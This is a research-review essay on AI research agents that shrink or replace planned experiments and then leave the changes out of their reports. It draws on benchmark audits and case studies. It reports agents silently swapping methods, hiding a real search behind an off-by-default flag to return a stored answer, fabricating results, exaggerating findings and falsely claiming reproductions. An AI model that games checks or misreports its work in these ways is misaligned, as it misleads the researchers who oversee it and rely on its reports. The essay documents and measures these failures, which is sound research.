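The project was about planning when actions have uncertain results. The agent that proposed it gave the example of crossing slippery ice near a pit, where a step north may become a slide left or right. A planner that averages over these outcomes may walk along the edge, but one that allows for the small chance of a fall keeps its distance. Tree search looks ahead through many possible sequences of moves, in this case inside a learned simulation of the environment. Making the search differentiable lets planning errors also train the simulation.

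A researcher behind one of the source papers had raised concerns about how much computing the project would need, and another specialist had worried about its technical complexity. The plan did not address these concerns, and the pipeline recommended running the project on one graphics processor in six hours, which Trehan and Chopra consider infeasible.

Claude Code's first problems were ordinary bugs. It had simplified the planner's internal state update incorrectly, so the program tried to multiply matrices of incompatible sizes. It had also written the planner to handle one state at a time, but the training loop passed it whole batches, which caused an error and multiplied the workload by the batch size. The plan also set a search depth of 50,000, which, according to Trehan and Chopra, added computation but no scientific value.

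After an hour, the run had completed less than 1% of its steps and was hitting the cloud service's time limits. Resuming from checkpoints would have avoided those limits, but the run would still have exceeded a six-hour budget. Claude Code could have rewritten the planner to process batches efficiently or lowered the search depth. Either change would have kept tree search in the experiment, though it is unclear whether it would have saved enough time. Instead, Claude Code rewrote the training script to use an actor-critic approach, in which one network chooses actions and another estimates how good they are. It justified the change as far more efficient and in line with current research.

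Anyone with access to the session log, the code or the evaluation agent's assessment can find this change. The script's file name is misleading, though, because the rewritten script is still called "train_s_dts.py", after the tree search it no longer contains.

The results would have been weak evidence about tree search even if the original method had run. The agent tested on FrozenLake, a simple grid game in which the player has to avoid holes in the ice. Both the new method and the baseline had failure rates of almost zero, so there was no room for improvement, and the agent used only one seed. The project is an example of a drastic reduction, but not of one left out of a final report, because it never produced a paper.

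### Simplification after other obstacles

A similar drift in the WM-2 project began with a programming problem, and Trehan and Chopra do not trace it to a memory or time limit. The project aimed to change how a world model, a learned simulation of an environment, is trained. Such models usually learn by reconstructing the pixels of an image, but WM-2 would have trained one to reconstruct a vision-language model's representation of the image.

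The experiment needed a working version of Dreamer, an established world-model method, as its baseline. The original Dreamer uses the TensorFlow library, but the prompt mentioned "modern ML practices", so the agent rewrote the whole method in PyTorch, a more popular library. The rewritten version did not work for the planned control task. One component produced images of 31×31 pixels and then 79×79 instead of the required 64×64, so the agent switched to another technique for that component. This was also the project whose code passed zeros instead of real rewards.

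Another mistake disabled the idea under test. The program could still calculate the new loss, but one call in the code kept its gradient from reaching the part of the model that was supposed to learn from it.

In a project that Trehan and Chopra describe, the agent kept simplifying instead of finding the original error. The baseline was 95% below established results. The evaluation agent rated the fidelity of the implementation "Low" and called for a complete rewrite before any new test. The problems were visible in the code and in this evaluation, and the project ended there without a paper.

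They also mention that agents sometimes simplified complex code or baselines because a language model can write only so much text at once. In other cases, agents ran their programs in a "sample" or "test" mode, which caused failures later in the pipeline.

The third drifting project, MARL-1, was meant to train agents to cooperate with unfamiliar partners in the card game Hanabi. The model simplified the method in two separate runs. Trehan and Chopra think it did so to fit the complete implementation into a single Python file, as they had asked. In one run, it added a note that the code was a short prototype and would probably not reach impressive scores. In the other, it produced the skeleton with the "fast" option described earlier. The model also kept returning to an outdated Hanabi library, and the project failed before it had results to evaluate. The "fast" option suggests that the amount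 of computation required played some part, but there was no documented timeout or memory error.

Fei and colleagues found a comparable switch in a quantum error correction task, where an agent had to search for the configuration with the lowest error rate. The agent's program contained a real search, but it ran only if someone turned on an option that was off by default. Otherwise the program returned a stored answer, apparently from an earlier search. The agent explained this in the code's documentation, but someone who only ran the program would see a plausible answer and could easily assume it came from a new search. Fei and colleagues classify the case as gaming the score and do not link it to a shortage of time.

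Trehan and Chopra's fourth project was the only one to produce a finished paper. It analysed the responses of existing language models, and they had chosen it partly because it avoided the computing problems of the earlier ideas. Their study is good evidence that agents replace difficult methods with simpler ones during a run, but much weaker evidence about what agents then tell readers, because the three projects that switched to simpler methods never produced a paper.

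### When one agent replaces the method and another interprets it

In AGON, the multi-agent system of Sun and colleagues, a coder agent may replace a method without telling the scientist agent, and only comparing the code with the plan reveals the change. For example, if a bug makes a training loop time out, the coder agent may wrongly decide that the method itself takes too long and replace it.

Sun and colleagues base their account on about three months of use in more than ten scientific fields. They do not link the drift to a particular run, so readers cannot tell how large the replacements were or whether any ended up in a paper under the original method's name.

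Agents also made other mistakes that wasted time. One agent trained a model for hours on a local machine's ordinary processor although a server with graphics processors was available. A coder agent that sees only the timeout could easily conclude that the method was too slow, when it might have been fast enough on the server.

In another example, an agent submits a job that should take five hours and sets an alarm for five hours later. A bug crashes the program after five seconds, but the agent does not notice until the alarm goes off. Sun and colleagues point out that a human researcher would check after about five minutes, because first runs often fail immediately. If the session has a fixed length, waiting this long could leave the agent so short of time that it later shrinks the experiment.

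### Misread limits

The clearest case of a wrong diagnosis comes from AutoResearchEval, a benchmark by Fei and colleagues. An agent running on the language model GLM-5.2 had to restore degraded images. It planned to use SwinIR, a strong pretrained restoration network, on a recent Nvidia graphics processor. The program took 73 seconds to process one 256×256-pixel image, then hung for another 127 seconds. The agent estimated that 73 seconds was about 1,500 times too slow, which implies it expected roughly 0.05 seconds.

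The agent had blocked the graphics processor by killing earlier processes, which left their "contexts" behind. A context includes the memory and other state that a program holds on the processor. The agent instead concluded that something was wrong with the processor's software environment and that networks like SwinIR were broken or impractically slow on this hardware.

At one point the agent correctly identified this cause, writing in its log that the stalls came from processes it had killed, that the processor was now clean and that SwinIR might work. But it ultimately blamed the hardware and trained simpler, weaker networks of its own. It wasted about 100 tool calls, and its final score was slightly below the best published result.

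The log contains both the wrong diagnosis and the correct one. Fei and colleagues do not say whether the agent's final report mentioned the switch. Even if it did, it could have given the wrong reason. A sentence such as "SwinIR was too slow on the available hardware" would disclose the switch, but it might lead other researchers to avoid a method that works on the same processor.

Agents can also misjudge how long a program has been running. In *A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline*, Horstmann, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents seven tasks from the analysis of fruit-fly experiments, such as tracking the flies in videos and detecting when they walk. The agents used Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4. The datasets were on average more than 250 times as large as those in the most closely related benchmark, so the agents had to manage long computations.

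Four times, an agent stopped a training run because it confused processor time with elapsed time. Processor time is the total across all cores, so a program that keeps 20 cores busy for 10 minutes uses 200 minutes of processor time. The agents believed their programs had been running 13 to 42 times as long as they had. Common Linux commands for listing programs show processor time in a column headed just "TIME", which may help explain the mistake.

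Even with a correct clock, an agent may apply different standards to different methods. In one trial, an agent had to locate 21 points on a fly's body. It first trained a network to produce a heatmap of each point's likely position in the image. After three epochs it decided that the network had "plateaued" and killed the run. It then trained a network to predict the coordinates directly. This network did worse at first, but the agent let it continue. Three epochs give little evidence of which method would have been better after full training, so the agent's choice depended heavily on which method it gave more time.

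The trajectories record these decisions. The agents had to deliver working programs and trained models, which Horstmann and colleagues tested on separate data, so the cases do not show whether a research paper would have mentioned the stopped runs. A paper that said "we chose coordinate regression" would be accurate but would omit that the alternative was trained for only three epochs.

Stopping processes can also end the whole trial. In two of 27 trials with Claude Code, the agent ran a command to kill all programs whose names matched a pattern. The pattern also matched the agent's own process, so both trials ended mid-task.

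An agent may also blame the data for a problem it has barely investigated. In a task from Fei and colleagues' benchmark, an agent had to recover physical parameters from observed data in six sub-problems, and was scored on its average improvement over a reference method. Five sub-problems scored between −2.38 and +0.93, while the sixth, about flow through a porous material, scored −12.1. The agent recognised that this sub-problem dominated the average and made one focused attempt to improve it. When that failed, it declared the problem "data-limited" and spent its remaining effort on a sub-problem where it already beat the reference. It raised that score from 0.38 to 0.79, which added only about 0.07 to the average. Fei and colleagues criticise how the agent used its budget, but do not accuse it of hiding anything.

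### Smaller experiments with time left

Agents sometimes shrink an experiment even when no limit seems to force them to. Horstmann and colleagues compared agents that worked on one task at a time with agents that had to build the complete analysis. The second group received all the instructions for the separate tasks but produced simpler solutions. Claude Code used fewer epochs to train its networks for locating body points. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, left out data augmentation, which creates altered copies of the training images to make a network more robust. Codex had used augmentation in every trial where locating body points was the only task.

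Average scores also fell between the separate task and the complete analysis, from 1.38 to 0.70 for Claude Code and from 1.36 to 0.25 for Codex, where 1.0 is a pass. The simpler training can explain only part of this. Across the complete analyses, nearly half of the model files for body points and walking did not follow the required format, so Horstmann and colleagues could not evaluate them. The researchers suspect that the agents perform worse on larger problems because they struggle to sustain attention and effort. If so, the size of the job would have led the agents to shorten training, even without a timeout.

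Agents sometimes handle long computations by working in parallel, which saves time without changing any of the experiments. In six of the 12 attempts at the complete analysis, the agent started a long script in the background, worked on another part and returned to the script later. All six used Claude Code, while Codex waited for each long script to finish.

In an extreme case of early stopping in AutoResearchEval, an agent running on the language model Qwen3.7-Max ended its attempt after about 65 seconds. It wrote a hypothesis, announced that it was stopping and said it was ready for the next instruction. The attempt contained no experiment and no final decision, so it could not mislead anyone about the results.

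All attempts in that benchmark had fixed time and token budgets. Fei and colleagues say that pressure on resources may have contributed to problems such as stopping early, though they did not compare the failures with the remaining budget. Such pressure can hardly explain an attempt that ended after a minute, but it may explain others.

Lee and colleagues had agents write follow-up papers to existing scientific work and removed the overall time limit. Each agent had eight Nvidia H200s for papers that needed graphics processors, and a server with 32 virtual processors and about 61 GB of usable memory for the others. In early tests the agents often stopped before they had a complete submission, so Lee and colleagues restarted each agent until it judged its own work complete, up to five times.

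Lee and colleagues examined 64 trajectories by hand and found that in 21 of them the agent had, without permission, replaced required work with fewer experiments, an easier comparison or a narrower objective. A lack of total time cannot explain these cuts, although memory limits or timeouts of single commands may have contributed to some of them. Among papers by the same agent, Lee and colleagues found no meaningful relationship between how long the agent ran and the share of requirements that the submission met.

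Planned experiments can disappear without any error message. In one example, an agent running on Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of mathematical functions at two values of a parameter, 6 and 7, but the launch script included them only at 7. The agent then wrote a second script to check whether all runs were complete. This script took its list of runs from the first, so it reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete, although the four runs at 6 had never started.

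The omission can be seen by comparing the original plan with the launch script. Lee and colleagues present the case as a failure of self-checking and do not say whether the paper mentioned the missing runs. It is also unclear whether the agent left them out to save time, since a simple mistake in the script would look the same.

Sun and colleagues describe agents that stop experimenting after several failures and declare the project ready for writing. A human who inspects the files then finds key experiments unfinished and results short of the required thresholds. AGON still updates its state document and produces a manuscript.

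An agent can also stop early and be open about it. Lee and colleagues describe a case where GPT-5.6 Sol developed a method that beat the baseline when fitted to 80% of the data and tested on the rest, but did worse than the baseline when fitted to the full dataset. The method also missed its target for learning from little data and performed worse on all three new materials the agent applied it to. After substantial attempts to improve the method, the agent stopped, although no time limit forced it to, and wrote a paper that reported these shortcomings.

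## How often reports and runs disagree

Case studies can show that an agent cut an experiment without reporting it, but not how common this is. The closest figures come from AutoResearchEval, the benchmark by Fei and colleagues that supplied several of the cases above. In 72.1% of attempts on the benchmark, the agent's code differed from the method it had claimed. That figure includes many other kinds of mismatch, so the rate of unreported reductions could be far lower.

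### The 800 attempts in AutoResearchEval

The benchmark has 100 tasks from seven fields, including biology, geophysics and materials science. In 70 of them the question is open, and the agent has to choose its own method after receiving a summary of what researchers believed and could not explain. Fei and colleagues took each of these questions from a published paper and withheld the paper's answer. The other 30 tasks follow an earlier benchmark, NatureBench, and have a numerical target, such as the best published score.

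Eight language models each attempted every task once, for a total of 800 attempts. Six of the models ran in Claude Code, GPT-5 mini ran in Codex, and Gemini 3.5 Flash ran in Google's Gemini CLI. No model ran in more than one harness, so if GPT-5 mini does better or worse than the others, the cause could be either the model or Codex.

Each attempt had four hours of working time, up to 32 processor cores and 150 GB of main memory. Each graphics processor had about 288 GB of memory, although two tasks could share one. With so much memory, the time limit was probably the more common obstacle.

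The prompt required agents to state which settings they had tested, what they had deliberately left untested, and whether anything had broken, stalled or needed a workaround. An agent that hid a reduction was therefore ignoring an instruction. But the prompt also allowed agents to leave the report unfinished if time ran low, as long as they completed a short results file. Some limitations may be missing because the agent never got to that part of the report.

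Experts read complete trajectories and sorted the problems they found into 45 failure patterns. An agent running on Claude Opus 5 then audited all 800 attempts, comparing each report with the code, logs and data behind it. It found about 16 patterns per attempt on average. Four of them are close to the subject here:

| Pattern | All attempts | Lowest model | Highest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code differs from the claimed method | 72.1% | 54% (GPT-5 mini) | 87% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
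| Claims cannot be traced to a run | 60.5% | 46% (Claude Sonnet 5) | 77% (Qwen3.7-Max) |
| Report omits critical limitations | 62.2% | 52% (DeepSeek V4 Pro) | 79% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |
| Report exaggerates findings and conceals negative results | 78.1% | 69% (GPT-5 mini) | 88% (Gemini 3.5 Flash) |

One attempt can count in all four rows, so the percentages cannot be added up.

### Which rates depend on the model

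The rate of fabrication varies most between models. Both Claude models invented results in 3% of their attempts, while Qwen3.7-Max did so in 36%. The rate of invented citations or experimental steps ranged from 14% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 66% for GPT-5 mini.

All eight models often exaggerated findings or concealed negative results, which can make a report misleading even when its numbers are real. Claude Opus 4.8 had the fewest problems overall, but it did this in 86% of its attempts, the second-highest rate.

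Fei and colleagues conclude that claims unsupported by the run appear at nearly the same rate in all eight systems. This holds for the five patterns they group under that heading, whose combined count per model varies by a factor of only 1.2. It holds less well for the two patterns in the table above. With 100 tasks per model, the gap between 54% and 87% for code that differs from the claimed method is too large to be due to chance. However, GPT-5 mini's low figure may not mean it is more honest. It gave up prematurely in 44 of its 100 attempts, more often than any other model, and an agent that implements less of its plan has less code that could deviate from it.

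### Why none of these is the rate of unreported reductions

The patterns cover many problems unrelated to running a smaller experiment. In one attempt, an agent estimated how much energy a neural network would use with half its connections removed. Its report gave 596 picojoules, but its results file gave 1,191.4, the same as for the full network. The agent had halved the number in the report because it assumed the hardware would skip the missing connections. No run supports the 596 figure, but the agent had not reduced the experiment.

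Another agent compared two object detectors that scored 0.015 and 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. Both were useless in practice, but the agent reported a 9.8-fold improvement. It exaggerated the finding but, as far as the account shows, ran the experiment at its planned size.

Other cases look much more like unreported reductions, but their cause is unclear. An agent running on Gemini 3.5 Flash studied gravitational-wave signals and claimed to use second-order self-force theory, a demanding way to calculate how an orbiting body affects its own motion. It cited a paper with such a calculation, but its code used a hand-written polynomial approximation instead and never loaded any data from the real calculation. Fei and colleagues don't say whether the agent did this to save time. The agent may not have known how to do the full calculation.

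An agent running on DeepSeek V4 Pro claimed to have analysed two historical texts in full, although the copies it had fetched broke off partway through. The limit here was on the length of the retrieved text, not on memory or time.

Fei and colleagues describe the 72.1% pattern in two different ways. In their discussion, it is a methods section about a procedure the code never implements, which would be a false report. In their formal definition, it is code that fundamentally differs from the method claimed in the *proposal*, which would include an agent that changes its method halfway and openly explains the change in its report. An unknown share of the 72.1% may therefore be disclosed changes.

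The audit also classed compute problems under several other patterns. One agent, running on Qwen3.7-Max, finished a simulation of how people and AI process archives and got a usable result. It then wrote a second version that took eight to nine minutes to run, decided this was too slow and announced that it would "drastically simplify it". The session ended before the agent wrote a report. The audit counted this as goal drift. The robot-grasping attempt counts as a misjudgement of feasibility, a pattern found in 9.9% of attempts. Of the 45 patterns, only this one mentions computing power in its definition, but it also covers plans that were too complex for other reasons. It applies even if the agent disclosed its cuts, as the grasping agent did.

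With the same four-hour limit in every attempt, the published rates cannot separate the effect of the limit from other causes.

The audit may have inflated the rates. Fei and colleagues told the auditing agent to find 25 to 40 distinct issues per attempt. A separate program normally rejected any audit with fewer than 28 issues, and it required at least ten about the execution and three about the writing. After a rejection, the next audit had to contain at least five more issues than the rejected one. The researchers set these quotas because an auditor without them tends to focus on whatever is most striking near the end of a long log. They also required checkable evidence for each issue, left doubtful cases out of the rates, and found reasonable agreement with human experts on 50 attempts.

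An auditor required to find three writing problems in almost every report will probably find some in good reports too. There are only four writing patterns, and the average attempt counted towards 2.4 of them.

No simple correction to these figures would give the rate of unreported reductions, because many of the counted attempts involve no reduction, and some reductions may be counted elsewhere, such as among the 46.8% of attempts with missing or weak baselines and ablations.

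### Agents' verdicts on their own experiments

*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested how often a check confirms an agent's report that its experiment worked. It asked four agents to reproduce one result from each of 100 papers presented at NeurIPS 2025, a large machine learning conference. The researchers chose each result and set the permitted deviation in advance. Each task had a budget of up to 96 H100-hours (hours on one Nvidia H100 graphics processor), based on an estimate of what the experiment needed. The agent decided how to divide the time into jobs.

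The best agent reproduced 41% of the results from papers with publicly released code, data and trained models, and 15% from papers with no released code.

At the end of each attempt, the agent filled in a structured report on what it had run, what it had measured and whether it believed it had reproduced the result. Claude Sonnet 5 then audited the attempt, treating the report as unverified. It traced each number to the run that produced it and checked the procedure, data and scale against the planned experiment. Human graders scored the same attempts without seeing the auditor's scores and mostly agreed with its verdicts.

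The agents gave a readable verdict in 359 of 400 attempts:

| Agent | Reproductions claimed | Reproductions confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 43 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 27 |
| Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 together | 66 | 36 |
| All four | 128 | 73 |

These totals give a minimum number of false claims. MiniMax-M2.7 made 43 claims but had only ten real successes, so at least 33 of its claims were wrong. By the same reasoning, at least 30 of the 66 claims by Qwen3.6-27B and Muse Spark 1.2 were wrong. In total, at least 63 of the 128 claims, or 49%, failed the audit. DeepSeek-V4-Flash left at least eight real successes unclaimed, though in some of those attempts it may have produced no readable verdict.

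Some false claims of success involve no unreported reduction. In 76 attempts, the agent ran a faithful version of the experiment and got a result outside the permitted range. If it called that a success, it judged the result too generously but hid no reduction. In 38 other attempts, the agent measured the wrong released file, such as a different version of the model, and in nine it repeated a number that came with the authors' code.

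Two repairs by DeepSeek-V4-Flash show how a careful audit can distinguish validated changes from unvalidated ones. On one paper, the authors' scoring program exceeded the job's memory limit, so the agent rewrote it and checked the new version against the original, which is good evidence that the two were equivalent. On another paper, a software package would not install. The agent used a substitute that it never validated, and the auditor disqualified the result. Salunkhe and colleagues found that agents in successful attempts disclosed their changes to released code and showed that the measured computation stayed the same.

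The audit used files that readers of a finished paper don't have. Salunkhe and colleagues mention an earlier benchmark, MLReplicate, that graded 45 manuscripts from six automated research systems. An automated review accepted ten of them. Human reviewers then reported fabricated or unsupported claims in 59% of their reviews of those ten. MLReplicate did not validate the experiments, so a well-written account of an experiment that never ran at full size could have passed both reviews.

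### What "complete" means in an agent's report

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) allows a similar comparison for newer models in software engineering. It evaluated nine models on 69 programming projects, each divided into 5 to 15 steps. A step might be to upgrade a programming-language interpreter to the next version. The agent had two to four hours for each step and built on its own earlier code. A separate program then tested the result, usually on cases the agent had not seen.

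Zeng and colleagues classified a sample of 2,157 final reports. The reports on failed steps divided as follows:

| Final report | Share of failed steps |
|---|---|
| Step complete, no failing check or missing feature named | 52% |
| Specific failing checks or missing features named | 26% |
| No final report | 19% |
| Lack of time given as the reason for stopping | 3% |

Of the steps that agents reported as complete without naming a problem, 57% had failed, compared with 65% of all steps. Out of 1,000 steps, that is 650 failures and 350 passes overall. Agents reported 338 of the failures (52%) and about 256 of the passes (73%) as complete, so 338 of the 594 steps reported as complete had failed.

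The report is more informative for some models than for others:

| Model | All steps that failed | Failures among steps reported complete |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 51% | 38% |
| Grok 4.7 | 86% | 82% |

The two Claude models named specific gaps in 68% and 52% of their failed steps, while no other model did so in more than 37%. In AutoResearchEval, by contrast, the older Claude Opus 4.8 omitted critical limitations in 60% of its attempts, close to the average of all eight models. The two studies used different models, tasks and definitions, so these results don't necessarily conflict. A failing software test may also be easier to report than a weakness in one's own experiment.

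Many of the false reports came from agents that didn't know their work was faulty. In one run, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote a program that arranges the elements of a web page. The program passed every test the agent had been given, but it sized one type of element wrongly. Only two of those tests covered that type, compared with 22 of the hidden tests.

In other runs the agent had seen the problem. A DeepSeek V4.1 Flash agent noticed that its program returned "not a number" where the documentation specified zero. It accepted this because the code from the previous release did the same, and it stopped with more than three hours left. This is closer to an unreported reduction, because the agent knew enough to warn its reader.

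### Unused time and compute

Agents in both studies usually failed with plenty of budget left. In RECLAIM, the average unsuccessful attempt used 29% of its H100-hours. The 48 attempts at the papers with the largest budgets used only 6.2% of theirs and produced one confirmed reproduction. In Multi-step SWE, only 12% of failed steps came within five minutes of the time limit. Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro were exceptions and used up their time in 39% and 24% of their failed steps.

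Compute limits can cause reductions even in runs that leave most of their budget unused, so unused budget doesn't show that such reductions are rare. An agent that expects to run out of time may cut an experiment at the start, for example by training for 10 epochs instead of 100, and so finish with most of its budget left. A memory error can force a change in the first minute, and a time limit on single commands can end a long run when the agent has used little of its overall budget.

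The size of the budget matters too. Salunkhe and colleagues matched their budgets to the experiments. They note that NatureBench, which gives agents four hours per task, attributed 24.4% of its failed runs to insufficient budget or time. AutoResearchEval has the same four-hour limit and based its 30 tasks with numerical targets on the same approach, so time pressure may well have contributed more to its failures than to those in RECLAIM.

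### An experiment that would give the rate

None of these three studies gave agents the same task with different compute budgets and checked what they disclosed. The budgets in RECLAIM differ between papers, but the papers with larger budgets also need longer and probably more complicated experiments, so comparing them would mix up the effects of budget and difficulty.

The rate of unreported reductions is the product of two other rates:

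share of runs with an unreported reduction = share of runs with a reduction × share of those reductions that the report omits

Lee and colleagues found unauthorised cuts in 33% of the trajectories they checked by hand, which gives a rough figure for how often agents make reductions. They did not measure how many of these cuts were missing from the papers. An experiment should measure both rates, because a tighter budget could affect them differently.

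Researchers could start with tasks like the image classifier in the constructed example, for which they know the full configuration and how much memory and time it needs. They should give the agent this configuration, because an agent that writes its own plan under tight limits might plan a small experiment from the start, leaving no reduction to record.

Each agent would then attempt each task with several time budgets, for example 25%, 50%, 100% and 200% of the time the planned experiment needs. The largest budget would show how often agents cut experiments when they don't need to. Memory should vary separately from time, because memory problems can more often be fixed without changing the experiment.

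The software should automatically record the settings of every run, including the batch size, epochs, seeds, test examples and components of the method. Graders who don't know the budget would compare each setting across the plan, the run and the report, as in the table for the constructed example. They would set aside equivalent repairs and decide whether a reader could reconstruct each remaining change from the report.

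Suppose the results looked like this (the numbers are invented):

| | 200% of needed time | 25% of needed time |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a reduction | 20% | 90% |
| Reductions missing from the report | 40% | 40% |
| All runs with an unreported reduction | 8% | 36% |

The tight budget more than quadruples the rate of unreported reductions because agents make more cuts, although they are no less open about them. If agents disclosed cuts more readily when they could point to a time limit, and omitted only 15% of them, the rate under the tight budget would be 13.5%. The researchers have to publish all three rows to distinguish these possibilities.

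About 30 runs per budget would usually be enough to detect a difference as large as the one between 8% and 36%. Estimating the 36% to within five percentage points would take about 350 runs. Both figures assume independent runs, but runs on the same task tend to go wrong in the same way, so using many tasks is better than repeating a few.

Missing reports could distort the measured rate of disagreement. Agents with very little time will more often end without a report, and those that do finish may be the ones that made the largest reductions. In RECLAIM, 41 of 400 attempts had no readable verdict even with generous budgets. The researchers should therefore give this rate both among all runs and among runs with a report.

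A first count is already possible without new runs. Fei and colleagues have released all 800 trajectories, and Salunkhe and colleagues have released theirs. Someone could search them for memory errors and timeouts, compare the settings before and after each one, and check whether the agent reported any change. This would show how often agents failed to report a change that followed a memory error or timeout, but not what the same agents would have done with a larger budget.

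## Why the change is missing from the report

In the constructed example, the agent lowers the batch size from 256 to 32 after an out-of-memory error. A reader will learn about this only if the agent records the new value as a departure from the plan, uses that record when writing the report, and mentions the change. If another agent writes the report, that agent also has to find the record. Most of the evidence comes from case studies.

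### The agent treats the change as a bug fix

An agent that is debugging changes a number in a file to clear an error, and the program runs. It can do this without referring to the plan, so it may never consider that it has changed the experiment. In the tree-search project, the coding agent announced a "new strategy" because it had replaced a whole method. Changing a 256 to a 32 is a much smaller edit, so an agent has less reason to mention it.

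Sometimes the agent doesn't detect that it has departed from the plan. Trehan and Chopra saw their coding agent declare its own hyperparameters in the code, with comments, instead of looking them up in the planning files. This was most evident with baselines, which need many settings, and it left the human in charge unsure which conditions the experiments had used. If the plan specifies a larger value for a hyperparameter and the agent's first version of the code sets it to 32, perhaps because 32 is a common default, the agent has made a reduction but has no change to record.

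Sun and colleagues describe the same behaviour in AGON. Several of their failure names and some of their examples closely match Trehan and Chopra's, so their account may not be independent confirmation. Neither group counted how often the behaviour happened.

Even a strict logging procedure may have no step for recording repairs. In *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026), a single language model designed an image classifier over about ten weeks. Before each experiment, the agent logged its motivation, the exact change and the compute budget. It then submitted the job and later added the result. The procedure had no separate step for recording changes made between the first entry and the result. When one experiment crashed on startup because part of the network was unused, the agent applied a one-line fix and resubmitted the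 job. That fix was probably harmless, but an agent could also cut the batch size with a one-line fix after an out-of-memory error, and the procedure had no separate step for recording that either.

### The record exists, but the agent no longer uses it

Even if the agent writes down that it lowered the batch size, the note may be lost before it writes the report. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, and a long project produces far more. Many harnesses therefore use context compaction, which replaces the agent's earlier working text with a shorter summary when it grows too long. The summary of a day's debugging might be "training now runs, accuracy 80%" and omit the batch size. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping a given detail, independently of the others, the detail survives seven summaries 48% of the time. In practice the chances are unlikely to be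 independent, because a detail that looks important will probably survive every time, while a minor one may be dropped from the first summary.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) observed agents losing track of their instructions. They gave agents the research questions of two machine learning papers that were not yet public, and the researchers who wrote those papers graded the results. The agents used Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for model calls, and access to graphics processors. The graders rejected both of the agents' papers. The agents had acknowledged rules about how long to explore before settling on an approach, but later ignored them. Both of their papers exceeded the page limit, and one of the two agents never used a paid review for which it had credit. Kirgis and colleagues attribute these lapses to "context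 rot during compaction".

This is only indirect evidence about changed settings, because the agents lost instructions and Kirgis and colleagues inferred the cause from the logs rather than by comparing runs with and without compaction. A software conflict in their study also complicates the explanation. It kept crashing the agents' sessions, so the harness reset one agent 14 times and the other five times. The agents lost some of their accumulated context at each reset, yet the two runs did not differ in the quality of the paper or the kinds of failure. Two runs on different questions make a weak comparison, and the agents could return to their project files after each reset, which probably limited the damage. A batch size in a configuration file would also survive a reset, but the agent might lose its reason for choosing that size.

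If the reason for a change isn't recorded, a temporary workaround can become the normal setting. Partway through Safdar and Saadeldin's project, the agent moved from CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-100, a similar photo collection with 100 classes instead of ten, and to a larger model. Without saying so, it kept settings that it had tuned on the smaller problem. For example, it continued to train without mixup, a technique that blends pairs of training images. Leaving mixup out had gained 0.68 percentage points on CIFAR-10, but turning it back on gained 0.77 points on CIFAR-100. The effects of two other settings also reversed, although differences in how the agent evaluated the models may explain part of this. The agent re-examined the settings only after a human told it to re-tune them.

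No memory or time limit had forced these choices, but a batch size of 32 could persist in the same way. Many sessions later, the agent could find 32 in the configuration file and assume it was the planned value.

The agent in this project could consult a detailed log, which Safdar and Saadeldin call "dense, honest", but the log eventually grew too large for the agent to attend to effectively. The agent then wrote a shorter synthesis, which made its later proposals more coherent. Safdar and Saadeldin did not measure how many entries the agent had overlooked, and their evidence comes from one run of one agent.

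Agents can also destroy a record by rewriting the file that contains it. Sun and colleagues list cases where a new version of a project's state file silently overwrote a human's instructions. A note about the batch size would be at least as easy to lose.

### The writer relies on the wrong files

Even when a coder agent in AGON tells the scientist agent that it has changed the method, later editing may drop the change. AGON keeps a project's history in an experiment log, separate from the state document. Before an external review, it cleans up the state document to set out the problem, claims, evidence, baselines, ablations and narrative for a later paper. A batch size that an agent lowered to save memory doesn't obviously belong under any of these headings.

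The writer agent has the project's other files as well as the state document, so it can find the 32 if it looks in the configuration file. Other agents then check the paper for unsupported claims and inconsistent numbers. If they compare the paper with a state document that still gives the planned 256, they will find nothing wrong.

Sun and colleagues use the term "responsibility gap" for the space between roles, where no agent has the job of checking. They think that dividing the work inherently creates this gap and that only a human can close it, because only a human sees across all the roles. This seems too strong, since AGON already has an auditor that compares the plan, the code and the results.

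A change can also get lost when one agent does all the work. In AutoResearchEval, one agent took each task from the plan to the report, and Fei and colleagues found that agents often wrote up the work they had meant to do rather than the work they had done. The files that contradicted the report were usually in the agent's own run directory, but the agent didn't check the report against them.

The effect on the reader depends on which files the writer uses. A writer that relies on the plan will report a batch size of 256, although the agent used 32. Trehan and Chopra had the opposite problem: their agent relied on recent files when it outlined the paper and did not consult the original idea and hypotheses, so the draft read like a list of experiments with no stated motivation. A writer with only recent files would correctly report a batch size of 32 but omit that the plan called for 256.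 This omission does less harm than reporting the wrong batch size, because the reader can still judge the experiment that the agent ran.

Evaluation can fail for the same reason. Trehan and Chopra's system repeatedly reported success despite clear failures. They traced this to the system using report files from the execution stage instead of the raw logs.

### The agent finds the flaw and leaves the conclusion alone

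The last chance to correct the report is usually a self-review, which was part of every task in AutoResearchEval. According to Fei and colleagues, agents identified a severe flaw in their own work but delivered the work without fixing it in 660 of 800 attempts (82.5%). This was the most common of the 45 failure patterns.

The forecasting agent described earlier is one example. It called its headline result "uninterpretable" but still opened the abstract with it. Another agent, running on GLM-5.2, tested whether a model benefits from an attention mechanism that combines different kinds of data. It created the test data itself and found no benefit. In its review, it noted that it might have built a dataset in which no model could gain much from combining the different kinds. It repeated the point in its limitations section but still concluded that the data had "refuted" the idea.

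Safdar and Saadeldin's agent also failed to do what it said it should. Near the end of the project, after several variations on one design had failed, it wrote that it should move to a fundamentally different family of methods. In the next turn, it proposed another variation on the same design.

The 82.5% figure covers severe flaws of every kind, including badly designed datasets and broken baselines, so it is not the share of reports in which agents hid a reduction. The agent may also have disclosed the flaw in the report, as the GLM-5.2 agent did, where a careful reader would find it but someone who read only the abstract would not. The figure is less certain than some others from this study because the pattern belongs to a group that depends on judging how well an agent reasoned. Fei and colleagues treat that whole group as lower-confidence because such judgments are harder to agree on.

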